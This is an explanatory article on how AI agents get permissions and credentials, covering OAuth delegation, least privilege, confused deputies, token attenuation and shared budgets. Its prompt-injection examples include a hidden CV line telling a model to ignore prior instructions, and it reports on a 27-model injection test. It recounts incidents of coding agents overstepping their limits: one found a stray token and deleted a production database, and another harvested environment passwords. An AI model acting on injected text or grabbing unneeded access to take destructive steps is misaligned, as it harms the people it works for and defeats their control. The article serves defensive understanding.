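# Permissions and credentials for AI agents that act for people

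## What does it mean to give an AI agent access?

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal someone gave it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Writers on computer security also use that word more broadly, for any person or program that holds authority in a system. An agent acts through tools, which are functions or services it can call. One tool might read a mailbox and another delete a file.

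Giving an agent access means arranging for some of its requests to other computer systems to succeed. Mail services, banks and company databases answer only people and programs that can show they are entitled to an answer. An agent that books a flight or sends a letter therefore needs credentials that these systems will accept, and what they accept limits what the agent can do. Most of the ideas for managing access are decades old and come from computers that many people shared. Giving that access to AI agents is new, and security agencies have been cautious about it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance written with partners abroad, advised organisations to introduce agents step by step and to keep them to low-risk tasks.

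### From a goal to a tool call

The model inside an agent produces only text. Before work starts, the program that runs the model, usually called the host, gives it a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as a call to "send email" with an address, a subject and a body. The host executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes another request or a final answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any such request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so reading a file counts as well as changing it. The paper cites a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The study found 177,436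 tools that developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026.

An agent may go round this loop many times, and nobody knows at the start where it will lead. In conventional software, the programmer has fixed in the code which function calls which, so an administrator can work out beforehand what the program will need. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent composes its sequence of steps while it runs. It does so from text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has read along the way. It may discover that a file exists, or that a tool does not do the job, only after seeing an intermediate result, but whoever grants the access has to decide before then. A narrow grant may stop the agent from reaching the goal, while a broad one leaves it with powers it turns out not to need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and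 AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to limit an agent to what it needs when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Zhou and Zhang work through the difficulty with a small office task. An assistant has to prepare a report from approved records and send it, once someone has reviewed it, to one named recipient. Call her Alice, a contact at a partner organisation. The task involves separate permissions for at least four things:

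1. Reading: the assistant opens the approved records, and no others.
2. Processing: it can draft the report on the organisation's own machines, or it can pass the records to an outside analysis service. The outside service receives a copy of the data, so that route requires permission to disclose them.
3. Sharing with a reviewer: the assistant hands the draft to another agent for checking, and a party that had no place in the original request now sees it.
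4. Sending: the finished report leaves the organisation. The permission covers this report, in its reviewed form, going to Alice.

None of these permissions implies any other. A clerk who is allowed to read a personnel file is not thereby allowed to send it to a stranger, and a system is mistaken if it treats access to records as permission to send them. The person who set the task could not have listed every permission beforehand, because the assistant needs permission to disclose information to an outside service only if it decides, partway through, to use one.

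### Who is acting, and what it may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether the requester may do what it asks. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because either can fail while the other works. For example, a mail service can verify that a request came from the report assistant, but that does not settle whether the assistant may write to Alice.

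A permission is a rule that allows a particular operation on a particular resource, such as reading one folder. A credential is something that proves identity or carries authority to a service, such as a password, a key, or a token that a service issues under the OAuth standard. The scope of a credential is the set of permissions attached to it, for example "read calendar". A grant is the authority that a principal gives an agent for a task, together with the limits on that authority.

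A grant and a scope can easily differ. In the report example, the grant amounts to "send the reviewed report to Alice", but the mail service may accept a credential whose scope is just "send mail". Zhou and Zhang observe that the service can then validate the credential correctly and still deliver a message that the principal never allowed. The restriction to Alice and the reviewed report was lost when someone translated the grant into a credential, so checking the credential cannot restore it.

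Having a tool does not give an agent permission for every use of it, just as having a refund button on the till does not give a shop assistant permission to issue every possible refund. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three common kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the model sees, but by default none of them checks whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values.

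To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a scripted tool call that switched a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed it because the default code checked only that the tool existed and that the account number had the right form. The merchant's system was a mock-up and the call was scripted, so the test shows how the software handles a bad call but doesn't measure how often a model would produce one. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's keys can be limited in scope, but a hurried developer ends up with the defaults.

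### Least privilege and complete mediation

Nearly all writing on the subject goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). It describes protection as a wall around each object worth guarding, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor presents. It also sets out eight design principles, drawn from experience with systems that had failed, and two of them dominate the discussion of agents.

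Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that an accident or error can do less harm in a program that has access to less. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. The military rule of "need to know" applies the same idea to people.

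Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a dependable way to identify the source of every request. It also counts against the common practice of checking once and remembering the answer to save work, because the authority may have changed since the check.

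A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless a rule grants it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to shut out someone who should have it, which soon comes to light, whereas a mistake in a rule that denies access tends to let in the wrong person, which may go unnoticed.

Both main principles are somewhat harder to apply to agents. Least privilege limits a program to the privileges its job requires, and a payroll program's job is settled. The report assistant can do its job in at least two ways, and if it uses an outside service, even the smallest set of privileges it needs includes a disclosure that local drafting avoids. Zhou and Zhang conclude that an agent's plan may require every permission it holds even when the task does not. Complete mediation is harder because a single call by an agent can set off effects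 in several tools and services, and a check on the initial call does not cover them all. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and saw a violation as a reason to look harder at a design.

### Lists, capabilities and ambient authority

A guard can keep a list of the people who may enter, or he can admit anyone who presents a valid ticket. An access-control list is like the guard's list, with each file or other resource carrying the names of those who may use it. A capability is like the ticket. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as an unforgeable ticket that, when presented, proves the holder may access the object.

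In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) reject the view, often found in textbooks, that access-control lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same information. That view relies on a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, where each cell records what that user may do with that file. A column is then an access-control list, and a row is a user's collection of capabilities. But the table leaves out how a program asks for things and how entries change over time. Under a list, the program gives the name of a file, and the system looks up separately whether the program may have it. A capability both identifies the resource and carries the authority to use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro are also wary of comparing a capability to a ticket, because a person can hand a ticket to anybody, whereas in the systems they defend a program can pass a capability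 only to a program that it already has a capability to reach.

They use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and simply open if the person walking up is worthy. Files on Unix, a family of operating systems, work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account the program is running under.

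Miller and colleagues note that, in practice, access-control lists name accounts rather than individual running programs, because no administrator could keep a list of programs that start and stop all day. An agent that runs inside a person's account therefore has all of the account's access unless someone restricts it. If the report assistant works this way, it has authority to read everything in the employee's folders, not just the approved records.

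### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of how ambient authority goes wrong. It tells a story that Hardy described as nearly true, about events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
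2. The company wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so the compiler also wrote to a file called STAT in SYSX. To make this possible, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its own directory.
3. Another file in SYSX, called BILL, held the billing information.
4. A customer came to know that name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output.
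5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the licence in order and agreed, and debugging text overwrote the billing information.

The compiler stayed within its own authority but used it on behalf of someone who had none. "Confused deputy" has since meant a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy traced the confusion to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who invoked it and the licence. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use.

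Hardy showed that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but customers had good reasons to ask for that. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Checking for BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the licence for an unrelated purpose. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" to select which of two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

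In a capability system, the compiler uses its own capability for STAT to write the statistics, and the customer gives it a capability for the debugging file to write the debugging output. A customer who has no capability for BILL cannot give the compiler one. Hardy was senior architect at the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, so he was not neutral, but his argument does not depend on his neutrality. Miller and colleagues, who are just as committed to capabilities, caution that a program must still keep track of what each capability is for. If it tries each one in turn until one works, it is as easy to confuse as a program that has none.

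### The agent as deputy

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar but older attack on databases, by submitting the user's input in a form that the database can never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection because they receive instructions and data as one stretch of text and predict what comes next. David C therefore calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and says that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

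Suppose one of the records for Alice's report contains a sentence asking the assistant to send Bob a copy of the report. Whoever wrote that sentence has no credential for the mail service but doesn't need one, because the assistant has one. If the assistant follows the request, the mail service receives a valid credential, a permitted operation and a well-formed address, so it sends Bob the report.

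The assistant is in a worse position than Hardy's compiler. The customer at Tymshare could choose a file name, and the compiler's code determined everything else. Text that an agent reads can influence both which tool it calls and the values it fills in. The assistant cannot ignore everything it reads, because it may have to look up Alice's address in a staff directory. Zhou and Zhang separate the cases by what each source is allowed to determine. The directory supplies evidence for a choice that the grant already allows, whereas the sentence about Bob would add a new recipient, and nothing in the grant allows a record to do that.

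Models do act on such text, though some much more than others. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the sort a business might choose for high volumes of work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 19%. Individual models ranged from one flagship model that never attempted the action to two cheaper ones that attempted it every time. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, so it doesn't directly measure losses in real use.

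An agent can become a confused deputy without any planted text if the person instructing it lacks authority. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks a company's agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. The agent queries the database with its own permissions when it should have used the employee's, which would have made the query fail. Authentication doesn't prevent this error, because the request really does come from the employee.

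## How does authority pass from a person to an agent?

When the report assistant sends a request to the mail service, the credential is the service's only proof of where the request came from. Organisations supply that credential in four main ways. The agent can log in as the employee, use an account that several programs share, have its own identity, or present a token that names both the agent and the employee it acts for.

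| Arrangement | What the service can see | What a thief of the credential could do | What a mistaken agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The employee, with no sign of an agent | Anything the employee can do, until she changes her password or ends the session | Anything the employee can do |
| Shared service account | The account, but not which agent or person is behind the request | Anything the account can do, under cover of every other program that uses it | Anything the account can do, including things the person asking has no right to |
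| The agent's own identity | Which agent is asking, but not for whom | Anything that one agent may do | Use its own permissions for a person who lacks them |
| Delegated token | Both the agent and the person | Only what the token's scopes cover, until it expires | Misuse an operation that the scopes cover |

### Borrowed logins and separate identities

When an agent logs in as a person, security writers call it impersonation, because the agent appears to the service as the user. They call it delegation when the service can still tell the agent from the person. Agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing generally impersonate the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, observes that such agents bypass the controls on a service's programming interface. A website can hardly tell their clicks from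 the user's.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent causes harm without any theft or malicious instruction. An agent working for a physician logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that don't specify its limits. The portal treats it as a physician and opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes. It adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information, but the physician overlooks it. If the credentials had included the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

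A shared service account distinguishes agents from people but not from one another. In 2026 guidance for companies that deploy agents, Microsoft warns that shared secrets erase accountability and make access slow to withdraw. Changing a shared secret cuts off every program that uses it, which gives administrators a reason to delay. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. The guidance describes patterns without giving counts, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

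Even a dedicated identity doesn't show the service who is behind the agent's request. When the company agent looked up salaries for an employee who had no right to see them, a token naming both the agent and the employee would have let the database apply the employee's permissions too. Delegation still requires a separate agent identity, because the token must name the agent. An agent may well need to use its own identity for some tasks, such as tidying a database overnight, and delegated authority for others, such as answering an employee's question. Microsoft finds that teams often fail to settle which applies.

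### An OAuth delegation, step by step

OAuth is the usual way to produce a delegated token. With it, a person can let one program use her account at another service without giving the program her password. South and colleagues use the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline.

The four parties involved are the person, a client, a resource server and an authorization server. The client is the program asking for access, and the resource server holds the data or does the work. The authorization server checks who the person is and issues the tokens. When the person uses an agent, the client is normally part of the host program that runs the model. The steps below follow the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), with the mail service as the resource server.

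1. The host sends the mail service a request without a token. The service refuses, and its reply indicates which scopes the request needs and where to find the authorization server.
2. The host looks up the authorization server's published details and identifies itself with a client ID.
3. The host makes up a long random secret. It opens the employee's browser at the authorization server and passes along a scrambled version of the secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the mail service.
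4. The employee signs in, reads what the host is asking for and agrees. Her password goes to the authorization server and never to the agent.
5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the host with a temporary code. If the reply names the server that issued it, the host checks the name against the one it recorded at the start.
6. The host trades the code for an access token and has to produce the original secret to do so. Someone who intercepted the code doesn't have the secret and can't use the code.
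7. The host attaches the token to every request, and the mail service checks it each time. If the agent tries something outside the token's scopes, the service refuses and lists the scopes required. The host can then go back to the employee to ask for more.

The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the host obtain new access tokens after the employee has gone home. This is convenient for long tasks, but it makes the refresh token more valuable to a thief than any single access token.

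An access token is often a short signed record called a JSON Web Token. One for the report assistant might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | employee-4821 | The person whose authority the request uses |
| `act` (actor) | report-assistant | The agent acting for her |
| `aud` (audience) | mail-service | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | mail.send | The operations the token covers |
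| `exp` (expiry) | 15:10 today | The time after which services should refuse it |

The authorization server signs the record, so the mail service can detect any alteration. Without the `act` field, the agent would be impersonating employee 4821, because the mail service could not distinguish its requests from the employee's own.

The scope limits how much of the employee's authority the agent can use. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) stresses that the scope doesn't define what the employee herself may do. The resource server has to work that out from its own rules. A token with the scope "read files" should therefore open only the files that the employee could open herself, but this depends on the resource server checking both the scope and her permissions.

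South and colleagues propose a more elaborate version with three linked tokens. An ordinary ID token describes the user, and an agent-ID token describes the agent, including its capabilities and limits if the developer records them. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both and can also state the agent's goal, its limits and an expiry time. A normal OAuth token is evidence that an authorization server recorded somebody's consent, whereas the delegation token carries the user's own signature. In the telemedicine case, the developer could have recorded in the agent-ID token that the agent could not watch video.

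### Making a stolen token less useful

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Several standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), published in a numbered series called RFCs, reduce the opportunities for misuse.

Suppose the assistant gives a valid token to a calendar tool that turns out to be malicious. If the mail service accepts the same token, whoever runs the calendar tool can send mail as the employee. To prevent this, RFC 8707 has the client name the intended service when it requests a token. The authorization server can then restrict the token to that service, and other services should reject it. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to name the server and forbids servers to accept or forward tokens meant for anyone else.

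That prohibition creates a problem for a tool that has to call another service to do its job. Under RFC 8693, the standard for token exchange, the tool sends the token it received to an authorization server and requests a new one for the next service. The authorization server can refuse, remove scopes or set an earlier expiry. The new token can name the tool as the current actor and list the assistant as an earlier one, so the next service can identify who is calling and for whom. The standard also permits impersonation, where the new token leaves out the actor, so using it doesn't guarantee that the agent remains visible. South noted in October 2025 that the link from a tool to the service behind it often relied on custom code.

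A thief who copies the mail token from a log file can still use it at the mail service. RFC 9449, known as DPoP, for "demonstrating proof of possession", prevents this by tying the token to a cryptographic key. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, and the authorization server links the token to the public one. With each request, the client sends a proof, signed with the private key, that includes the time and the request's method and address. The service accepts the token only with a matching proof, so a thief who doesn't have the private key can't use the copy.

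FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for high-risk services such as bank transfers, requires tokens tied to their holder by DPoP or a comparable method. The Model Context Protocol has clients send bearer tokens, and its authorization rules don't include DPoP or token exchange in the list of standards they build on. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, published final guidelines in September to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

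These measures protect against outsiders, but an attacker who takes over the agent's machine may get the private key along with the token. They also don't stop prompt injection, because the agent itself sends the resulting request.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A model can repeat any credential it can read. South and colleagues consider an agent that buys a flight. The traveller could type her card details into the conversation and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but then the card's security and the spending limit would both depend on the model behaving well. South and colleagues recommend leaving the card with a booking service that stores it securely and enforces a spending limit.

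A credential broker lets an agent use a secret without seeing it. The agent sends the broker a request, such as "pay invoice 114". The broker checks the request against the permissions the user granted, adds the secret, forwards the request to the service and returns the result. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems of this kind. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without revealing any reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out the operation only if it matches that description.

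Brokers also help with older services that can't read a delegated token. South describes a gateway that swaps a detailed agent token for the simple key the old service accepts. The service gets no more information than it would with a shared account, so the gateway has to record who acted for whom. South also describes an extension to the Model Context Protocol that sends the user to a trusted web page to enter a password or card number, so the secret doesn't pass through the agent's client.

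Hiding the secret from the agent doesn't limit what the agent can ask for. A broker that adds the mail key to every request becomes a confused deputy unless it checks each request against the grant. A broker also holds many secrets in one place, which makes it worth attacking.

### Passing authority on

The report assistant gives its draft to a reviewing agent, which might call a translation agent. Surapani and colleagues point out that these handoffs between agents can branch and merge as well as run in a line. Attenuation means narrowing permissions each time one party passes them on, so that no recipient holds more than the giver.

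*Bounded Agents* (2026) expresses the rule as an overlap. A sub-agent receives only those permissions that its parent holds and its own role also allows:

scope of sub-agent = scope of parent ∩ scope of the sub-agent's role

If the assistant may read records, read the draft and send mail, and a reviewer's role covers reading drafts and consulting the staff directory, the reviewer may only read the draft, because that is the only permission in both sets. The surrounding infrastructure works this out, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction can't give its sub-agent extra permissions. The design also sets limits, including on how many times authority may be handed on, irreversible effects and the amount of computing used, and these can be lowered but not raised along the chain.

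Token exchange is one way to carry this out, with the authorization server issuing a narrower token at each step. South also describes token formats that let the holder do the narrowing without contacting anyone. One of these, the macaroon, relies on a function called HMAC, whose output nobody can produce without the right key. The issuing service has a secret key *k* and computes a tag for the token:

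t₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier)

To add a restriction c₁, such as "read only", the holder uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)

The holder passes on the token identifier, the restriction and t₁, but keeps t₀. The recipient can add another restriction in the same way, but can't remove the existing one without t₀. The service knows *k*, so it can recompute the sequence of tags and check the last one. Biscuit, another token format, achieves a similar result with public-key signatures.

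South compares token exchange with Macaroons and Biscuits. Token exchange keeps policy in one place and makes access easier to withdraw, but each step requires a call to the authorization server. Macaroons and Biscuits avoid that call but make access much harder to withdraw. In either case, attenuation ensures only that a sub-agent has no more authority than its parent, so the sub-agent may still have far too much if its parent does.

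Opinions differ on how well OAuth suits chains of agents. South considers it adequate when one organisation controls both the agents and the services and the user is present, but it may fall short across organisations or when work continues long after the user has left. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, think OAuth suits such chains poorly in general. In their example, a coding agent asks a ticketing agent to do something for a developer. This takes several nested tokens, whose contents stay fixed even when circumstances change.

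One proposal is for the service to consult a live graph of who has delegated what to whom, with conditions such as "only inside the company network". Proofs and speed tests on large synthetic sets of permissions support the design, but they can't show whether a real organisation would keep its graph accurate. Short-lived tokens offer some of the same benefit, because the authorization server can reconsider each time it renews one.

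### Two agents and one purchase

Attenuation doesn't enforce a limit that several agents share. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a person authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Neither has more authority than the first agent, and both keep to their own limits, but the person can end up with two items.

*Global Coherence* (2026) gives the general result that two agents sharing a budget can each make a payment that is valid from the same starting point, but together exceed the budget. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, each agent may validly spend 6, for a total of 12. More checking between the agents doesn't help, because neither can see the total.

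One remedy is to divide the budget in advance so that the shares add up to the whole. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with an allowance of 10 could give a sub-agent −5 and be left with 15. The next release fixed this. Division is simple, but one agent can't use what another has left over. A limit of one printer can't usefully be divided, because giving one agent 1 and the other 0 amounts to choosing the buyer beforehand.

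The other remedy is a shared ledger in which agents reserve part of the limit before they use it:

1. Agent A asks the ledger to reserve one printer.
2. The ledger finds that one is available and sets it aside for A.
3. Agent B asks for one too. The ledger finds none available and refuses.
4. Agent A buys the printer, and the ledger marks the reservation as used. If the shop confirms that the purchase did not go through, the ledger makes the printer available again.

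The ledger has to check and reserve in one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could check while one printer was still available, and both would get a reservation.

If the connection fails before the shop replies, it may be unclear whether a purchase went through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a system that keeps the money reserved while the outcome is uncertain. The system releases the money if it receives verified confirmation that the purchase didn't happen. If the outcome is never established, the system can write the amount off permanently but can't reuse it. The person might then end up without a printer, but that usually costs less than buying two.

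Retrying after a failed connection raises a similar problem. In ordinary software, each attempt at the same purchase uses the same identifier, so a shop that records identifiers can ignore duplicates. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout, so its next attempt no longer matches the first. If it tries a different shop, that shop has no record of the earlier order. Only the ledger can connect the two attempts, and only if the system treats both as the same purchase.

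A ledger is useful only if agents cannot buy without it. To address this, the system in *Provable Authority* (2026) reserves capacity before it issues a single-use credential. Few systems have all these parts. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues identify the field's two main unresolved gaps as enforcement while the agent runs and limits on combined use.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

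The Model Context Protocol is the most widely used way to connect agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Authorization remains optional in the protocol. The OAuth steps apply to tools an agent reaches over the web, while a tool running on the user's machine gets its credentials from its local environment, typically a key someone stored there.

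The July 2026 revision tightened several checks. If a reply names the authorization server, clients must now compare that name with the one they recorded. This guards against a malicious server that tricks the host into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Servers don't yet have to include the name, though a later revision will probably require it. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that clients must keep credentials from different authorization servers separate.

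The revision also discourages dynamic client registration, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) had allowed. This method let any program register itself and receive a client ID, and South objected that it produced large numbers of anonymous clients that no one was accountable for. In the preferred replacement, the client ID is a web address where the client publishes a description of itself.

Much of this depends on unfinished standards. The July text still cites both OAuth 2.1 and the new form of client ID as IETF drafts. In his October 2025 paper, South describes a proposed OAuth flow that puts both the user's identity and the agent's in the token when an agent acts on a user's behalf. Another proposal would let companies create and remove agent accounts much as they do staff accounts. A third, Web Bot Auth, has agents sign their web requests so that a site can recognise the platform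 they come from, but it doesn't establish whom the agent is acting for.

In the United States, a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth and colleagues asked how to handle delegation and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's. The project would begin with agents inside organisations and leave aside those from untrusted outside sources. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the user or system operating them.

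*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten NIST principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent is accountable in its own right and traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal and temporary. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. They cover consumer agents as well as those inside organisations. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet satisfy every principle, and it plans demonstrations followed by a practical guide.

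Some payment protocols replace broad scopes with signed instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user wants. As South describes it, an intent mandate records the general instruction, such as "buy a printer for under £150". When the agent finds one, the user approves that purchase by signing a cart mandate. If she has authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, but only for a purchase that meets her conditions exactly.

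*Provable Authority* explains that the protocol ties each mandate to the contents of the transaction, so a mandate to buy one printer isn't valid for an order for a different one. Two other payment protocols address related problems. One, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how agents check out, and the other, from Visa, lets merchants verify which agent they are dealing with.

A mandate's signature remains valid if someone presents the mandate again. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to Google's protocol, to prevent reuse when several requests arrive at once. This requires a record of used mandates, much like the ledger for the printer.

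## What do agents do with access they do not need?

An agent may come across authority beyond what people deliberately give it through tokens, brokers and signed mandates. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, found a stray token and used it to delete the company's live database.

### The PocketOS deletion

Both companies involved published an account. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, wrote as the founder of PocketOS while the data was still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote for Railway, which hosted the database. Put together, they give this sequence:

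1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.
3. It went looking for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
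4. It sent Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, with the token attached. The token covered everything in the account, and Railway's programming interface carried out the request at once, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume turned out to hold production data, which the company's customers were using. The backups stored with it disappeared too. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

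The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives that date, and Crane was writing on the Saturday about the previous afternoon. A news report copied in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday that year.

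That Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of people who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old, and he spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware quotes a 27 April post in which Crane says Railway's chief executive told him the data had been recovered. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

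A token that allowed only changes to domains would have stopped the deletion, because Railway would have refused the request. Crane says that Railway offered no such token and that every token had full power. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. He says a customer could confine a token to one workspace, project or environment, which limits where the token works. The only option he describes with detailed permissions for particular actions is an OAuth login meant for outside apps. A token confined to the production environment could apparently still have deleted the production volume.

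Railway's website already delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that a customer could undo it, but its programming interface did not. Railway has since added the same delay there. The delay would have let the request through, but the data would have been saved, so the result for Crane would have been much the same as if the request had been blocked.

### Was it the agent or the token?

There are reasons to blame the agent. Its job was in staging, but it searched outside that job for a credential, used one made for another purpose and took the drastic step of deleting a volume without asking. Crane had also given it written rules. When he asked for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question that invited a confession. It does help show that the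 rules were in the agent's instructions, since Crane recognised them from Cursor's documentation and his own project. The rule it quoted was about irreversible commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, so deleting a volume broke the spirit of the rule more than the letter.

The other view is that the token should never have had such power. Railway received a valid credential and a request that the credential allowed, and a badly written script or a tired engineer could have sent the same one. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that the agent "guessed wrong with root access", meaning unrestricted access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames a decision to let an agent reach production code, but by Crane's account nobody made that decision, and someone had left a token in a file that the agent could read.

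Both views can be right, because the deletion required both an agent that would attempt it and a token that allowed it. Narrowing the token is the more important repair, since its limits hold whatever the model does, while written rules work only if the model follows them. Crane himself concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice. Still, a narrow token in that file would not have stopped the agent from searching for a broader one elsewhere.

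### Secrets files and a misconfigured role

An agent can do harm just by reading. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case from NordLayer, a security company. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions gave the location of the one access token the assistant needed. The token was in a file that also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time sent the contents to an outside AI service.

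Then the assistant encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. Instead of reporting that the token was missing, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that a machine makes available to its programs), which contained more passwords. As at PocketOS, the agent responded to an obstacle by looking for more access. It did at least recognise the leak and advise the engineer to replace the credentials.

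NordLayer's other example is less clear. An assistant could not get certain pages through the approved connection to a company's internal documentation, so an employee asked whether a new token would get round the restriction. The assistant confirmed that it would. The employee suggested the workaround, though TechRadar describes this as an agent bypassing company rules. NordLayer found both cases with its own monitoring product, so it has an interest in publicising them.

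Amazon disputes a Financial Times report about Kiro, its coding agent. The newspaper reported that engineers let Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025 and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Standard's account of the report, customers could not use the system for 13 hours. Amazon said the cause was "user error", not AI, and blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the event.

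According to The Stack, Amazon said that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", while a senior employee told the Financial Times that there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies the second outage. It did not say in its statement what Kiro did, and the agent could still have chosen to delete something even if the role had too many permissions. Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to production, which is some evidence that it did not think the old arrangement was safe.

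An incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, also raised concerns about agents and access.

### When a tool fails

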